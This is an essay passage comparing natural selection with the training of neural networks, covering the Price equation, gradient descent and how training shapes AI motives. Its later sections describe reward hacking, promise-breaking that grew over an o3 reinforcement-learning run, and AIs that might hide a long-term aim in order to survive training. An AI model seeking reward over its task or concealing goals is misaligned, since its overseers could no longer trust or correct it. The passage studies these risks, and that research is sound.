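A more general comparison comes from Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*. He starts with the first term of the Price equation, the covariance between a trait and relative fitness (fitness divided by its average). This covariance always equals the slope of relative fitness against the trait, multiplied by the trait's variance. Frank calls the slope a force, f, and the variance a metric, M. He adds a bias term, b, for changes that don't come from this force, and a noise term, ξ. The change in the average is then

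Δθ̄ = M·f + b + ξ.

The one-generation selection formula, p' = p·w_A / w̄, also describes how a very simple learner is trained. Suppose the learner picks between two actions with probability 0.5 each, and the first earns a reward of 1 and the second earns 0. The learner multiplies each probability by exp(0.5 × reward), which is about 1.65 for the first action and 1 for the second, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. The new probabilities are 0.62 and 0.38. In the formula, the probabilities replace shares, and the multipliers 1.65 and 1 replace fitnesses.

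| | Moths | Learner |
|---|---|---|
| Starting share or probability | 10% | 50% |
| Weights of the two types | 3 and 2 | 1.65 and 1 |
| Slope (force) | 0.476 | 0.490 |
| Variance (metric) | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Change | +4.3 points | +12.2 points |
| New share or probability | 14.3% | 62.2% |

Gradient descent has no population of variants, so it has no variance. Frank includes it by supposing that the variants cluster ever more closely around their average. The slope then becomes the gradient at a single point, f, and the metric has to come from something other than the variance. In gradient descent, the metric is the step size, η, so the change is η·f.

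Algorithms that share this form can behave differently. Suppose the learner stores its preference for the first action as a number θ and picks that action with probability p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)). Reweighting adds 0.5 to θ every round. Gradient ascent on expected reward adds η·p(1 − p), which is also 0.5 in the first round if the step size η is 2, but shrinks as p rises. After one round, p is 62.2% with either method. After ten, it is 99.3% with reweighting and 94.1% with gradient ascent. Dividing the gradient by p(1 − p) and setting η to 0.5 would make the two methods identical, which in Frank's terms means giving them the same metric.

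### From a shared formula to shared causes

Frank calls his law "simply a notational partition of change" and distinguishes several ways of using it. In a descriptive use, such as a census of moths, we observe the old and new frequencies and define fitness as their ratio. In a deductive use, we start with the fitnesses and calculate the new frequencies. The learner is a deductive case, because the rewards come first and the computer uses them to set the probabilities. Numbers that would only record a change in the moth census can therefore help to produce one in the learner.

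Frank's law also covers Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence. Suppose a doctor thinks two diseases equally likely, and a test result is 1.65 times as probable under the first as under the second. She should now give the first disease a probability of 62%. Her calculation matches the learner's, but it involves no reproduction or reward. When two processes share a mathematical identity, whatever follows from the mathematics alone applies to both, but we can't conclude that their causes are alike. Similarly, we couldn't use the Price equation to distinguish plants that shade their neighbours from plants that happen to land on cleaner soil.

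Different causes can even produce the same path. In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) studied networks trained by random mutation, where a computer proposes small random changes to the parameters and keeps or discards them depending on their effect on the loss. They proved that when the mutations are very small, this is equivalent to gradient descent with random noise, and that the noise disappears when averaged over many runs. Yet only the mutation method produces variants and discards some of them, whereas gradient descent calculates the slope of the loss.

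In *Direct From Darwin*, Grimmer (2026) criticizes Frank's law as "taxonomic rather than generative" because it classifies an algorithm's parts but doesn't specify what kind of evolving population, if any, would behave like the algorithm. Grimmer therefore starts with a population of asexual organisms whose genes are continuous numbers, like a network's parameters. Their fitness doesn't depend on which types are common, and mutation is random. He follows the average of one narrow group within this population and proves that, to a good approximation, it climbs the gradient of log fitness with added noise.

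If mutation adds μ² to the variance each generation, and the group's variance goes from V to V′, the noise must have variance μ² − (V′ − V). With μ² = 0.01 and V = 0.04, the noise variance must be 0.01 if the group's variance stays constant and 0.02 if it falls to 0.03. The narrower group requires more noise because splitting a population into narrower groups scatters their averages more widely.

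Grimmer concludes that many standard training algorithms become faithful simulations of evolution once they include this noise. Adam, one of the most widely used, needs a further change because its momentum term keeps the parameters moving in their earlier direction even where the gradient is zero. A population with no differences in fitness can change only by drift. So the result doesn't show that ordinary training runs are natural selection. Their noise usually comes from sampling the data and isn't necessarily the required size. A process can also simulate evolution faithfully without being evolution, as a spreadsheet does when it correctly forecasts the share of dark moths in a population.

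Grimmer's groups also bear on whether selection depends on how it is described. He imagines a maze in which all the corridors are equally fit, the walls are deadly, and the exit leads to higher fitness. A single lineage reaches the exit by drifting, but the population as a whole reaches it without drift, because mutation spreads it steadily along the corridors while selection removes whatever hits the walls. Grimmer says that drift helped the first organism out if we consider its lineage, but not if we consider the population. A statisticalist might welcome this, but a causalist can reply that one answer is about the path of a single lineage and the other is about the spread of all of them.

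### Causes that a programmer can change

Gradient descent alters one set of parameters, whereas in natural selection the proportions of types in a population change. The change in gradient descent is therefore transformational, as if soot had stained each moth. The learner's probabilities shift like the shares of two types, but nothing in the computer corresponds to 62 organisms of one type and 38 of the other.

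Training also differs from natural selection in what we can intervene on. As Matthen and Ariew pointed out, we can't switch off selection in the sooty wood without changing something else, but the corresponding experiment in training is easy. A programmer can leave the learner's rewards at 1 and 0 but set the step size to zero, and the probabilities will stay at 0.5. Reversing the update would lower the first action's probability to 0.38. The computer calculates or stores the loss, the gradient and the step size and then uses them, and engineers often change one of them directly, for example by capping unusually large gradients.

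Neither causalists nor statisticalists were writing about neural networks, so applying their arguments to training is an extrapolation. But a statisticalist seems able to accept that a stored gradient causes the parameters to change, because this is an ordinary event inside a machine. Average fitness, by contrast, is calculated by biologists and not used by the organisms themselves. Causal claims about training are therefore easier to defend than causalism about natural selection, and they don't support it.

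### What evolution suggests about trained goals

According to a common argument about AI, evolution optimized humans to pass on their genes, yet people use contraception, so a network trained to do something may not end up with that as its goal. Critics answer that evolution had no constant target. It favoured pale moths, then dark ones, then pale ones again, while engineers can reward the same thing throughout training. Critics also point out that people limited family size long before modern contraception and still want sex, children and many other things that selection favoured. On this view, human history is weak evidence that trained goals will last.

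The critics are right that "optimized for fitness" makes a measure of success sound like a target. But the argument needs only the weaker premise that selection can favour a desire because of what it led to in past conditions, and that the desire can lead elsewhere when conditions change. This can happen even if the reward stays constant. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of a program that was rewarded for collecting a coin. Because the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, the program learned to run right rather than to seek the coin.

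It is also unclear which part of evolution corresponds to training. CuriousApe11 (2023) suggested in the forum post *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* that natural selection shaped the brain's structure and its rules for learning, so gradient descent is more like those rules than like selection itself. The researcher Steven Byrnes broadly agreed, but noted that others give learning within a lifetime a smaller role. He added that evolution isn't needed to show that a program trained on a reward may not have the reward as its goal, because other examples would do. The coin example is better because it involves an actual trained network.

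### Whether training selects for motives

Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argued against assuming that reinforcement learning produces programs that want reward. Turner called an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers reward to completing its task when it can have only one. He argued that reward changes a network's parameters in ways that strengthen whatever computations led to the reward, but that the network need not come to value reward itself. The essay concerned methods that adjust a network's actions directly, without a model of the world.

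In a later essay, *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner still held that reward is not by definition a network's goal. But he thought reward optimizers were more likely than he had in 2022, because language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, and reinforcement learning could then strengthen thoughts about it. Others have objected that even the methods he discussed might produce a network that searches internally for reward.

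In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) try to predict an AI's motives from what training rewards. They call any computation that influences an AI's actions a cognitive pattern, and say that training selects a pattern if the pattern gains influence. For example, if a circuit makes a robot more likely to grab nearby rubbish, and grabbing it earns a reward, training strengthens the circuit.

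Several kinds of motive would do equally well in their simplest model. An AI might want reward itself, or something close to it, such as continued influence over the AI's behaviour. It might have an unrelated long-term aim and seek reward to survive training and pursue that aim later. Or it might have a mix of narrower motives that together earn the maximum reward. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), stresses that these AIs could behave identically in training and very differently afterwards. It also warns that the model leaves out reflection, which might be the main source of an advanced AI's motives.

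The selection formula shows why rewards alone can't separate such motives, though applying it to motives is only an illustration. Suppose an AI is four times as likely to act on the motive its developers intended as on a desire for reward, and both lead to the same rewarded action. Each round multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, so the ratio stays at 4 to 1. Mallen and Shlegeris make a similar point when they say that predictions must also account for which motives were likely to begin with. But if the reward is flawed, so that acting on the intended motive earns 0.8 while acting on the desire for reward earns 1, the ratio shrinks by a factor of e^0.1 each round, and the two motives are about equally likely after 14 rounds.

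This is Sober's problem of telling which of two co-occurring traits selection favours. He suggested separating them by experiment, and Højmark and colleagues have done something similar with motives. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. They change those beliefs by training two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader prefers one style of code and the developer prefers another, and the other set swaps these preferences. If the copies differ in the direction the grader prefers, the model is following the grader's preferences rather than the developer's. Instilling only a belief about the grader's preference would be less informative, because the model might infer that users want that style too.

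They tested several stages of a reinforcement-learning run of o3, an OpenAI model, before any safety training. The tendency to side with the grader grew over the run, while sensitivity to other authorities changed less and stayed near zero. In honesty tests, beliefs about what the grader rewarded affected the late version's tendency to break a promise much more than the early version's. As a check, they also measured a model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its rewards. Its average preference for the grader's style rose from 33 percentage points before that training to 86 after it.

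This is good evidence that beliefs about the grader affect what these models do, and that the effect can grow during training. It doesn't yet show that training selected *for* this sensitivity in Sober's sense, because the sensitivity might have grown alongside some other ability that earned the rewards. Researchers could test this by changing the model's beliefs about the grader during training and seeing whether its rewards change. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that the method also doesn't distinguish an AI that values reward for its own sake from one that seeks it for some further purpose.

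### What we can say about training

The table applies the two interpretations of natural selection to common descriptions of training. The verdicts are extrapolated from each position and don't come from its defenders.

| Description | If selection is a cause | If selection is a statistical summary |
|---|---|---|
| "Training selected for doing X" | True if doing X earned reward and the updates made X more likely | True on the same condition, as a claim about particular rewards and updates |
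| "Selection pressure pushed the network towards X" | Acceptable if "pressure" means a difference in reward | Acceptable only as a summary of the updates |
| "Training selected for wanting X" | True only if wanting X helped to earn the reward | The same |
| "Training wants X" | False | False |

Causalists and statisticalists disagree only about the second description. A causalist can say that the difference between the rewards for two actions caused the network to change. A statisticalist will say that each update caused its own small change and that "pressure" is a name for the sum of those changes. The disagreement makes little practical difference for the learner, which compares both rewards in every update, because either side would expect equal rewards to leave its probabilities at 0.5.

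"Training wants X" is false on either interpretation because neither a cause nor a summary needs to have a goal. Engineers may want X, and a trained network may come to want it, but each claim needs its own evidence. Someone who says that training "wants" short answers usually means that short answers earn more reward, which can be checked by comparing the rewards of short and long answers.
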